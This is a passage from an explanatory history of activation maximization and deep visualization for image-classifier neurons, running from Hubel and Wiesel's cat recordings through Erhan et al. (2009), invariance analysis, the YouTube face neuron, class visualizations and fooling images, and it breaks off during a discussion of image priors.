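# The single-feature assumption in activation maximization and the history of deep visualization for neural networks

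## Neurons, features and preferred inputs

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a single neuron in a trained artificial neural network responds to. A program searches for the input, usually an image, that maximizes the neuron's output, and a person then looks at the result. It belongs to a family of methods called deep visualization, which synthesize images to show what the parts of a network respond to or encode.

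Early users of activation maximization published one image per neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, pointed out that this practice assumes each neuron detects only one type of feature. A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge or a face. Some evidence supported the assumption in 2009, but counterexamples turned up within a few years, and in late 2026 researchers were again disputing how much of the assumption is true. Most of the dispute concerns networks that classify images.

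### Inside an image classifier

A neuron (many papers write "unit") is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and in most modern networks replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when $a$ is high. The clipping at zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Some older networks use a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, instead. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, which then stay fixed.

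Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, most layers apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network whose input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move across the input two pixels at a time. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with one activation per position. All the activations in a channel come from the same weights, so they measure the same pattern at different positions. For this reason, people who speak of a "neuron" in a convolutional layer usually mean the whole channel.

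A first-layer neuron at a given position depends only on a small patch of the image, called its receptive field, which here is 7 by 7 pixels. The network then pools, keeping the largest activation in each 3 by 3 block, so each input to the second layer depends on a patch 11 pixels across. Receptive fields keep growing from layer to layer. Near the top, the network has fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the entire layer below and so from the entire image.

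Most of the networks in this history learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 competition set has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet, the best-known network of the period, has 650,000 neurons in five convolutional and three fully connected layers (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a journal reprint of the original paper). The last layer of such a network has 1,000 class neurons, one for each label. Training raises the "bell pepper" neuron's activation on photographs with that label and lowers it on the rest. This activation is a raw score. A final step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

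Every neuron between the input and that last layer is a hidden neuron. CaffeNet, the close relative of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues studied, has 4,096 of them in each of the two layers just below the class neurons. Hidden neurons have no assigned labels, so researchers have to experiment to find out what they respond to.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) starts its account of the field from the fact that neural networks are, broadly speaking, differentiable with respect to their inputs. For any neuron and any image, one can compute how fast the activation would change if one colour value of a pixel increased slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such derivatives, which together form the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the same calculus that training uses to change the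 weights.

### Why only the first layer comes with pictures

A first-layer filter of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has the same format as a small colour image, so one can print it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that among inputs $x$ of bounded overall size, the one that most excites a first-layer neuron is proportional to its filter $w$. This is because $w \cdot x$ equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when $x$ points the same way as $w$. Filters from networks trained on handwritten digits often look like pen strokes, and those from networks trained on natural photographs often look like edges.

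In the second layer this stops working. The weights there attach to 96 channels instead of three colours, and nobody can print a picture in 96 colours. One might try to translate back to pixels by replacing each channel with its first-layer filter and adding the filters up in proportion to the weights. But this skips the nonlinear step between the layers, and a formula in Erhan and colleagues makes it possible to see what goes missing. Let a second-layer neuron compute $h = v \cdot \sigma(Wx)$, where the rows of $W$ are the first-layer filters, $v$ holds the neuron's own weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

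$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\big)\,W$$

This is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but the weighting depends on $x$. With ReLU, for instance, $\sigma'$ is one for each first-layer neuron that is active on the current image and zero for the rest. So the change that would most excite the second-layer neuron differs from one image to the next, whereas for a first-layer neuron it is always the same. A second-layer neuron therefore has many preferred pictures, which need not be similar.

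Zeiler and Fergus observe that before 2013, researchers mostly visualized only the first layer for this reason. Deep visualization developed to visualize the layers above it.

### Preferred stimuli in the brain

Neuroscientists had the same difficulty much earlier, and without access to the weights. They described a cell by its preferred stimulus, the one that makes it fire most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), traces activation maximization to this practice, and in particular to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the brains of cats. At first they showed the cats light and dark round spots, and the cells did not fire. Their first success was partly luck. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that one day in 1958, after hours of recording, they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope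 and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun".

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence its firing. They classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple". In a simple cell's field, light in some areas raises the firing and light in others suppresses it, and a map of these areas usually let them predict the response to any shape. For many of these cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The map of a simple cell's field is also a picture of its preferred input, much as the map of a first-layer filter's weights is.

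The remaining 70 cells were "complex", and mapping them with small spots of light failed because the spots often produced nothing useful or mixed responses across the field. One such cell needed a horizontal slit, which could lie almost anywhere within a field three degrees across. The cell fired when the light came on in the lower half of the field and when it went off in the upper half. This is arguably one feature with a great many equally good stimuli. So cells that a single best stimulus describes only in part had already been reported in 1962.

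In the 1960s, Jerzy Konorski proposed that "gnostic" cells high in the cortex code for categories of object, and Jerry Lettvin spoke of a "grandmother cell" that would respond to the sight of one's own grandmother. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, neither proposal was easy to test until researchers could record from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory.

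*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports single-neuron recordings from eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a typical session, a patient saw about 90 images, six times each, for one second at a time. A cell in one patient's right hippocampus fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (but not other images of Catwoman), and the written words "Halle Berry". Shared shapes or colours could not explain why the cell responded to both her face and her written name.

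The cell was an extreme case. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Each unit was either a single cell or a small cluster of cells that the electrodes could not separate. Fifty-one of the 132 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object, and only eight of the 132 responded selectively both to an individual and to the written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a higher share, 86 of 314 selective units, but it defines "selective" as responding to exactly one picture, so the two rates are hard to compare. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in this region tend not to represent sensory features, which would make the response to a name less surprising.

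Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to call the Halle Berry cell a grandmother cell. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object, and sessions of about half an hour could cover only a tiny part of everything a patient might recognize. Finding an effective picture so quickly also suggested to them that each cell responds to other people or objects. If a cell responded to only one of the thousands of people a patient knows, a set of 90 pictures would rarely include that person. A neuron from the same study that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*.

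Neural network researchers knowingly adopted the idea. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) cite grandmother neurons as the inspiration for their attempt to train a face detector from unlabelled images. Erhan and colleagues compared their study of individual units to neuroscientists' study of individual cells and acknowledged that both have limitations. The worry about unexplored stimuli applies to networks too, because although a researcher can show a network far more than 90 images, the space of possible images is still too large to search completely.

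### Three claims in one

The claim that a neuron detects one type of feature can mean any of three things. The one-peak claim is that the neuron's activation, as a function over the space of images, has a single peak, and climbing from any starting image leads to it. The one-image claim is that a single picture is enough to show a person which inputs make the neuron fire. The one-concept claim is that all the inputs that strongly excite the neuron are instances of the same thing.

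A neuron can have a single peak and still respond to two unrelated concepts. Suppose the patterns $u$, the face of a cat, and $v$, the front of a car, each have length one and don't overlap, so that $u \cdot v = 0$. A linear neuron with weights $u + v$ has exactly one peak among images of length one, at $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, where its activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The cat alone and the car alone each give an activation of 1, which is 71% of the maximum. The image at the peak superimposes the cat and the car, a combination that hardly ever occurs in real photographs. If searches from different starting images all ended at that picture, they would establish that the neuron has one peak, but not how many concepts it responds to.

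In the reverse case, a neuron has two peaks but represents one concept. Suppose another neuron outputs the larger of $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$, where $u$ is now a dog's head facing left and $v$ is a dog's head facing right. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a similar case in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each inhibiting the other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to both.

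A single image can also be enough to describe a cell that has more than one best stimulus. The complex cell in the cat has a different best stimulus for each position of the slit, but a drawing of one horizontal slit, with a note that it may lie anywhere in the receptive field, describes the cell almost completely. The Halle Berry cell is harder to draw. It plausibly stands for one concept, but nobody who saw only a photograph of the actress would predict that the cell also responds to her printed name.

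### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

When one image cannot describe a neuron, the different inputs that activate it may or may not share a concept. Nguyen and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several types of input, and they call each type a facet. For example, the neuron for the bell pepper class has to respond to green, red and orange peppers, which look different but share a concept.

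A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a hidden neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images synthesized to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct elements. Their glossary treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted ones, alongside "real" multifaceted neurons such as the dog-head detector.

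For a class neuron, the label determines what counts as one concept. The "grocery store" neuron must fire for both rows of produce and a storefront, even though they look little alike. Hidden neurons have no label, so a person has to judge. A neuron that responds to human faces and lion faces, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as multifaceted, fits easily under the single concept "face". A neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow is harder to classify, because they are two people but also part of one television series. Any count of polysemantic neurons therefore depends partly on how broad a concept the judge accepts.

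The field's vocabulary has made it harder to see the question of whether a neuron can detect more than one feature. Nguyen and colleagues give "feature" and "feature detector" as other names for a neuron, and their 2019 survey uses "neuron" and "feature" interchangeably, which makes it awkward to describe a neuron that detects two features. Olah and colleagues instead define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the case where all the weight falls on one of them. Under this definition, experiments can test whether a network's features line up with its neurons.

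## 2009 to 2012: Activation maximization begins and finds one peak per neuron

Activation maximization got its name in a technical report that Erhan and three colleagues at the University of Montreal finished in June 2009. They wanted to see what neurons above the first layer respond to, using a procedure that would work on any network whose gradients can be computed. They searched the space of all possible images for those that excite a neuron most, because they saw no need to restrict the search to images in a data set. They also saw problems with the obvious alternative, which was to run a set of images through the network and pick out the ones that excite the neuron most. Someone would have to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and it is hard to tell by eye which part of an image the neuron reacted to.

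### How the search works

Let $h(x)$ be the activation of the chosen neuron on the image $x$, with the network's weights held fixed. Erhan and colleagues looked for

$$x^* = \underset{\lVert x\rVert = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h(x)$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on the norm, the problem may have no solution. For example, a first-layer neuron's $w \cdot x$ doubles whenever $x$ doubles, so any image that gives a positive value can be scaled up to give a larger one. They set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the data set. For $h$ they used the neuron's summed input before the sigmoid. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the same image maximizes both the summed input and the sigmoid's output.

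The search starts from noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, takes a step in that direction, and rescales the image to the required norm:

$$x \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{x + \eta\,\nabla h(x)}{\lVert x + \eta\,\nabla h(x)\rVert}$$

It repeats this until the activation hardly rises any more. The step size $\eta$ needed some tuning, but one value worked for all the neurons in a layer. The resulting pixel values can fall outside the range of a real image. Erhan and colleagues tried forcing the digit images back into that range and got worse pictures. Apart from the fixed norm, nothing kept the result close to a natural image, and penalties for that purpose came some years later. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same objective and gradient step, but without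 the fixed norm.

They tried the method on two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. One was a deep belief network, in which each layer learns the probabilities of the patterns it receives from the layer below. It can also run in reverse to generate images. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to reconstruct a clean input from a damaged copy. Here, the damage consisted of turning random pixels black or white. Neither kind of training uses labels, so every neuron in the published pictures was a hidden neuron.

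The images were small. One data set had 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a program had made by stretching and bending digits from a smaller collection called MNIST. The other had 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. The search therefore had to set 784 numbers for a digit and 144 for a patch, compared with 150,528 for the colour images that ImageNet networks take in.

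### Most starts led to the same picture

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each neuron and kept the image with the highest activation. They printed one image per neuron, showing 36 neurons from each layer for the digits and 144 for the patches. Some of the third-layer images for the digits looked like rough digits. The patch networks had neurons that responded most to gratings or corners.

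Erhan and colleagues printed the results of all nine starts side by side for a few third-layer neurons of the autoencoder. The activation of such a neuron is a highly non-convex function of the image, so it could have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs will stop at whichever one it reaches first. Yet most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern and reached similar activations. The researchers called this surprising. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the functions were more "unimodal" than expected, meaning closer to having a single peak, at least for networks trained on such data.

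The report's introduction overstates the evidence. There, the authors write that the maximum was found consistently for all the random starts tested, but in the results section they write "most". They judged similarity by eye, showed four examples for each data set, and did not report how many neurons gave different results from different starts.

The nine random starting images were also similar to one another. When every pixel is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the image is grey noise. The angle between two such images is about 41 degrees, because its cosine is close to 0.75 (the average product of two pixels, 1/4, divided by the average square of one pixel, 1/3). Two unrelated directions in a space of 784 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. All nine searches therefore began in the same region of image space and might all have missed a peak far from it.

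In a second test, Erhan and colleagues fed each neuron's best image to the network and recorded how the other neurons responded. They normalized the responses to discount neurons that are active for very many patterns. Each image mostly excited the neuron it was made for. This is good evidence that the images are specific to their neurons, but it reveals little about how many peaks each neuron has, because a neuron with a second peak would pass the test just as easily.

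### What nine starts can hide

Erhan and colleagues did allow for neurons with several peaks. In that case, they advised, one can average the images, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. These options differ a good deal in what they reveal, as a neuron with only two inputs can show. Let

$$h(x) = \max(x_1,\; 0.9\,x_2)$$

and restrict $x$ to the unit circle, so that the norm is always one. Think of $x_1$ as the amount of one pattern in the image and $x_2$ as the amount of another. The neuron has one peak at $(1, 0)$, with an activation of 1, and another at $(0, 1)$, with an activation of 0.9.

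Suppose the starting points are spread evenly over the quarter of the circle where both inputs are positive. The search climbs towards $(1, 0)$ if $x_1$ is larger than $0.9\,x_2$ and towards $(0, 1)$ if it is smaller. The boundary is where $x_2/x_1 = 1/0.9$, 48 degrees from the $x_1$ axis. About 53% of the starts end at the first peak and 47% at the second.

If researchers keep only the best of nine results, they see the second peak only when all nine searches end there, which has a probability of $0.47^9$, or about one in a thousand. The published picture would almost always show only the first pattern, even though nearly half of the searches had found the second, which reaches 90% of the activation.

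Averaging does worse, because the average of the two optimal images is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ after rescaling to length one. Its activation is 0.71, which is lower than either peak and close to the minimum between them, 0.67. Showing all nine results would reveal both peaks more than 99% of the time.

Even that works only because the two peaks attract similar shares of the starts. If the second peak attracted 5% of them, all nine starts would miss it with probability $0.95^9$, or 63%. When nine starts agree, one can be 95% confident only that no other peak attracts more than about 28% of starts.

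### Two modes for some digits, and failure on larger patches

The 2009 report describes a second method that works only on the deep belief network. It holds the chosen neuron on, resamples the network's top layers many times, and passes the result down to the pixels. Each pass gives a sample image of what the network generates when that neuron is active. For the natural patches, a neuron's samples all showed roughly the same pattern. For the digits, there seemed to be "one or two modes for each unit", and the average of a neuron's samples looked like either one digit or two on top of each other.

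The samples came from the second layer of the belief network, whereas the pictures from nine starts came from the third layer of the autoencoder, so the two findings don't contradict each other outright. The two methods also answer different questions. Erhan and colleagues relate them through Bayes' rule:

$$p(h{=}1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h{=}1)\;p(h{=}1)}{p(x)}$$

Activation maximization looks, approximately, for the image that maximizes the left side. Sampling draws images from $p(x \mid h{=}1)$, the distribution of images given that the neuron is on. If that distribution is concentrated around a single image, both methods find it. Otherwise, their results can differ. Suppose a neuron switches on with probability 0.9 for one image of a seven and 0.8 for one image of a nine, both images are equally common, and nothing else turns the neuron on. Sampling would produce the seven 53% of the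 time and the nine 47% of the time, while activation maximization would return only the seven.

Samples also looked more like real digits or patches, while the maximized images looked more like parts of them. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might be a more accurate description of the neuron, since a sample also reflects the other neurons that help produce it.

Both methods broke down when the authors moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to patches of 20 by 20, which have less than three times as many pixels. The searches no longer converged on one image, and the samples had many different modes, so their average stopped being meaningful. The authors suggested that the methods had worked on digits and tiny patches, where they found a single peak per neuron, because such data is simple to model. They thought it "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer neuron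 as images grew, but hoped that convolutional networks would make it possible again.

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues applied activation maximization to another deep belief network trained on digits, and again recovered nearly the same image from most random starts. The images suggested that first-layer neurons detect strokes, second-layer neurons detect parts of digits, and third-layer neurons detect whole digits. The group in effect accepted that each neuron in these networks had one peak, but warned more explicitly than before that one image per feature "does not do justice to the non-linear nature of that feature", because it leaves out the set of patterns on which the feature is highly active.

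### How far a neuron tolerates change

Even a neuron with one peak may respond almost as strongly to many other images. Theorists who modelled cells in the visual cortex had worked on this problem before 2009. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied artificial neurons of the form

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Hx + f^{\top}x + c$$

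where $H$ is a matrix, $f$ is a list of weights and $c$ is a constant. They trained these on patches of 16 by 16 pixels that moved, turned and zoomed across photographs, using a rule that favours outputs which change slowly over time. The resulting neurons behaved much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat. Berkes and Wiskott, too, looked for the best image of a fixed norm, and nearly always found a small striped patch.

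They had two reservations about describing a neuron by that image. The first is that the image might be unlike anything the neuron normally receives. Other kinds of image would then cause most of the neuron's activity and might describe it better. One sign of this would be an activation far above the neuron's usual range. They therefore called the description "at least incomplete", though they still found optimal images very informative in practice.

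The second is that the optimal image doesn't show which changes the neuron tolerates. Nearly every change from a peak lowers the activation, so the neuron has no strict invariances there, whereas at an ordinary point on a slope the image can change in a great many directions without affecting the activation. Berkes and Wiskott therefore looked for the directions in which the activation falls most slowly from its peak.

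All images of norm $r$ lie on a sphere, so they moved along great circles, starting at the best image $x^{+}$ and heading in a direction $w$ of length one at right angles to it:

$$x(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; x^{+} + \sin\alpha \; r\,w$$

The curvature of the activation at the start of this path is

$$w^{\top}Hw - \frac{1}{r^2}\left(x^{+\top}Hx^{+} + f^{\top}x^{+}\right)$$

It is always negative or zero, because $x^{+}$ is a maximum. The second term is the same for every direction, so the activation falls most slowly in the direction where $w^{\top}Hw$ is largest. An eigenvector calculation gives this direction, then the next slowest at right angles to it, and so on. Berkes and Wiskott showed the result in short films that moved away from the best image until the activation dropped below 80% of its maximum or the angle reached 90 degrees.

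For one neuron, the activation fell most slowly in the direction that shifted the stripes sideways. After 90 degrees it was still 99.6% of the maximum, even though the new image has no pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original. In another direction the stripes rotated, and the activation fell below 80% at 55 degrees. Of the 50 neurons studied, 46 had at least three invariances that were significant when compared with 50,000 random functions of the same form and matched output. The best image for such a neuron is one of many that are almost as good, though they typically vary in ways that are easy to describe, such as position, size or curvature.

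Le, Ngiam and colleagues at Stanford then extended the method to networks whose neurons are not quadratic. Their paper *Tiled convolutional neural networks* (2010) had proposed a type of network that could learn invariances beyond the tolerance for shifts built into ordinary convolution. On a companion web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, they objected that the optimal stimulus "is just a single image" and reveals little about the range of inputs a neuron accepts. Their method, set out in *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, first finds the best image, then computes the Hessian there, the table of all second derivatives of the activation, and uses it in place of $H$ in the calculation above. The program moves from that image along the eigenvectors where the activation falls slowest and fastest,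 until it drops below 70% of its peak.

They demonstrated it on a one-layer network trained on small greyscale photographs. One neuron's best image was again a striped patch, and the five directions of change that reduced its activation least corresponded to shifting, turning and resizing the stripes. The activation fell fastest when the stripes' edges turned in opposite directions, which suggests that the neuron is sensitive to whether the edges are parallel.

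Some untrained neurons, with random weights, also had neat, grating-like best images, but their tolerant directions were often messy and matched no recognizable transformation. A gallery of best images alone could therefore make an untrained neuron look as if it had learned something.

This kind of analysis still describes only the area around one peak. In the two-input example above, near $(1, 0)$ the neuron outputs $x_1$, exactly as a linear neuron with a single peak would. A walk along the circle from that point stops at the 70% limit after about 46 degrees, just before the activation begins to rise towards the second peak. Zeiler and Fergus later raised a different objection, that the invariances of higher-layer neurons are too complex for a quadratic approximation to capture well.

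Erhan also continued in this direction. The abstract of his talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, which he gave as a doctoral student, describes work in progress on tools that display the "invariance manifold" of upper-layer neurons. This is a continuous curved surface made up of images that a neuron responds to in much the same way. But showing a single best image for each neuron remained far more common, and in 2018 Cadena, Weis and colleagues still found that invariances had received comparatively little attention.

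It is also possible to measure tolerance without synthesizing images. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), gave each neuron a threshold that it would exceed on about 1% of random inputs, and said that it "fires" above that threshold. They then took inputs that excited the neuron almost maximally, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The score is the second rate divided by the first:

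$$S = \frac{\text{firing rate near the neuron's best inputs}}{\text{firing rate on random inputs}}$$

For one test they used video at 60 frames per second and counted the five frames before and after a strong input as transformed versions of that input. In a convolutional deep belief network, the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. With a 1% threshold, a score of 19.3 means the neurons fired on roughly 19% of the neighbouring frames. In stacked autoencoders, extra layers improved the scores only modestly.

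The score averages over all of a neuron's strong inputs, so a neuron that responds strongly to two unrelated things could score as well as a neuron that responds to one. Goodfellow and colleagues recognized this limitation and, like Quian Quiroga and colleagues, acknowledged that the Halle Berry cell might respond to other things too. They also tried scoring their artificial neurons by how well they matched the object categories in a standard photo collection, but none of their networks gave good results. They suspected that existing methods of training on unlabelled natural images could not yet produce single neurons that respond selectively to one category.

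### The face neuron

Three years later, two members of the Stanford group, Quoc Le and Andrew Ng, reported such neurons together with six researchers at Google. Le and colleagues built a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable weights and trained it for three days on 1,000 machines. The training data were 10 million unlabeled frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of the smaller patches they sampled from these frames. The network was an autoencoder, trained to reconstruct its input with few active neurons.

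To look for a face detector, they assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects from ImageNet. They tried 20 thresholds for each neuron and counted an image as a face when the neuron's activation was above the threshold. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

Choosing the best of many neurons on the same images used to measure its accuracy inflates the result somewhat, but the controls suggest that this effect was small. The best neuron in the same network before training reached only 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch taken from the training images, reached 74.0%. When the researchers removed the training frames in which the face detector had found a face and trained the network again, the best neuron fell to 72.5%, so the original neuron's selectivity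 came largely from training on faces.

They found other neurons that picked out cat faces, with 74.8% accuracy, and human bodies, with 76.7%. The baseline was again about 65% for both, and the best simple filters reached about 67% and 68%.

To check what the face neuron responded to, Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that activated it most and also ran activation maximization with the norm of the image fixed at one. They considered the two methods complementary, because top-ranked test images can reflect noise and a numerical search can get stuck on a local peak. The synthesized image was a blurry but recognizable face, and the one for the cat neuron showed a cat's face. Le and colleagues took the face images as confirmation that the face neuron had learned the concept of faces.

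The images fit the accuracy figures, but they could not show what else activated the neuron. Test images are also limited, because a neuron's top images can only come from the set used to test it. For example, the top images for the body neuron were all black and white because every picture in that test set was.

The network's design also rules out a unique best image. Its first pooling layer adds up the squares of linear filter responses and takes the square root. Flipping the sign of the input doesn't change the squares, so an image $x$ and its negative $-x$ produce identical outputs in that layer and every layer above it. (Preprocessing gives the network inputs with values on both sides of zero, so $-x$ is the negative of the processed image.) The negative of the image that most excites the face neuron therefore excites the neuron equally. Both images show a face, so this doesn't contradict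 the claim that the neuron represents one concept.

Le and colleagues also tested whether the neuron tolerates changes to a face, using ten face images that they shifted and resized and ten more series of heads turning in depth. The neuron tolerated these changes well. Grandmother neurons had inspired the study, and Le and colleagues suggested that a baby might in principle learn to group faces together by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward. The comparison with a grandmother neuron overstates how reliably the artificial neuron detected faces, since at 81.7% accuracy it misclassified almost 6,800 of the 37,000 test images.

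## 2013 to 2015: Visualizing large image classifiers, and the first neurons with several triggers

Le and colleagues had to search for their face neuron, but in a classifier trained with labels, the class each output neuron represents is known in advance. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied activation maximization to such a classifier, and believed they were the first to do so with one trained on ImageNet. Their network was similar to AlexNet but narrower, and was trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes.

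Over the next two years, the synthetic pictures became much easier to recognize. Several groups also looked at what else excited the neurons and found some with triggers that a single picture did not show.

### One image for each class

Let $S_c(I)$ be the activation of the neuron for class $c$ on the image $I$. Simonyan and colleagues looked for

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

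Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the image. This objective lets the norm vary but penalizes larger norms, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At any maximum, the gradient of $S_c$ must equal $2\lambda I$, so the image is a scaled copy of the neuron's gradient at that image. For a linear neuron with weights $w$, the image is $w/(2\lambda)$. A fixed norm would give the same pattern, but here its brightness depends on $\lambda$.

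The search started from an image of all zeros. The network was trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so Simonyan and colleagues added that average back at the end. Because every search started from the same image, the experiment produced one picture per class and could not show whether other starting points led to other peaks.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score $S_c$ rather than the probability that the softmax computes from all 1,000 scores. The probability can rise because the other scores fall. In a network with only two classes, scores of 10 and 9 give the first class a probability of 73%, while scores of 2 and −5 give it 99.9%, although its own score is much lower. A search that maximizes the probability may therefore mainly remove evidence for other classes. They also tried maximizing the probability, and the pictures were less clear.

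Their published images contain recognizable pieces of the classes, such as dog faces and fox ears. In the caption, they point out "how different aspects of class appearance are captured in a single image", but they did not pursue the remark. As with the superimposed cat and car, a viewer can't tell from such a mixture whether the neuron would respond to each part alone.

### High scores for unrecognizable images

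Like the fixed norm of 2009, the penalty on the norm does not steer the search towards natural images, because television static and a photograph of a dog with the same norm receive the same penalty.

A search can even find an image that the network assigns to a class but that shows no part of the object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. In the examples they published, AlexNet classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a person can hardly see the difference.

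Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that unrecognizable images can also score highly. They used an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept, for each class, the image with the highest probability so far. One version changed pixels independently, while the other evolved a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

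On a network for handwritten digits, both versions took fewer than about 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. With the patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

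Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures. The patterned method could in principle have produced them, because visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images that both people and the network recognized. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient search of Simonyan and colleagues with small changes, including following the softmax probability. This search also produced mostly unrecognizable images, at 99.99% confidence, so evolution was not the cause. Adding a penalty on the norm made the images easier to recognize and lowered the confidence slightly.

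In their explanation, training teaches a classifier $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, which only requires it to divide the space of images into regions, one per class. The region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A search that moves away from the boundaries with other classes will usually end at an image deep in the region and far from any photograph. A model that had also learned $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could discount such images.

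The evolved images often contained a feature that distinguishes the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, and a person who knew the label could often see the connection. So the optimum is sometimes meaningful, but it can contain only the cues that separate one class from the other 999 and none of the features the classes share.

Separate runs of evolution also produced different kinds of image for the same class. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned several distinguishing features for each class. This is evidence against the one-peak claim for class neurons, but it is not very direct, because a probability near 100% only requires a score well above those of the other classes, and evolution may stop improving an image before it reaches a true peak.

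### Blur, decay and clipped pixels

The remedy was to build some knowledge of $p(x)$ into the search by hand, as an image prior. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, argued that earlier priors had simply been too weak. Instead of writing a penalty into the objective, they cleaned up the image after each gradient step:

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

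Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $r_\theta$ is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural. They tried four such operations.

The simplest is decay, which multiplies every pixel value by a number just below one. It has much the same effect as the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues and stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture.

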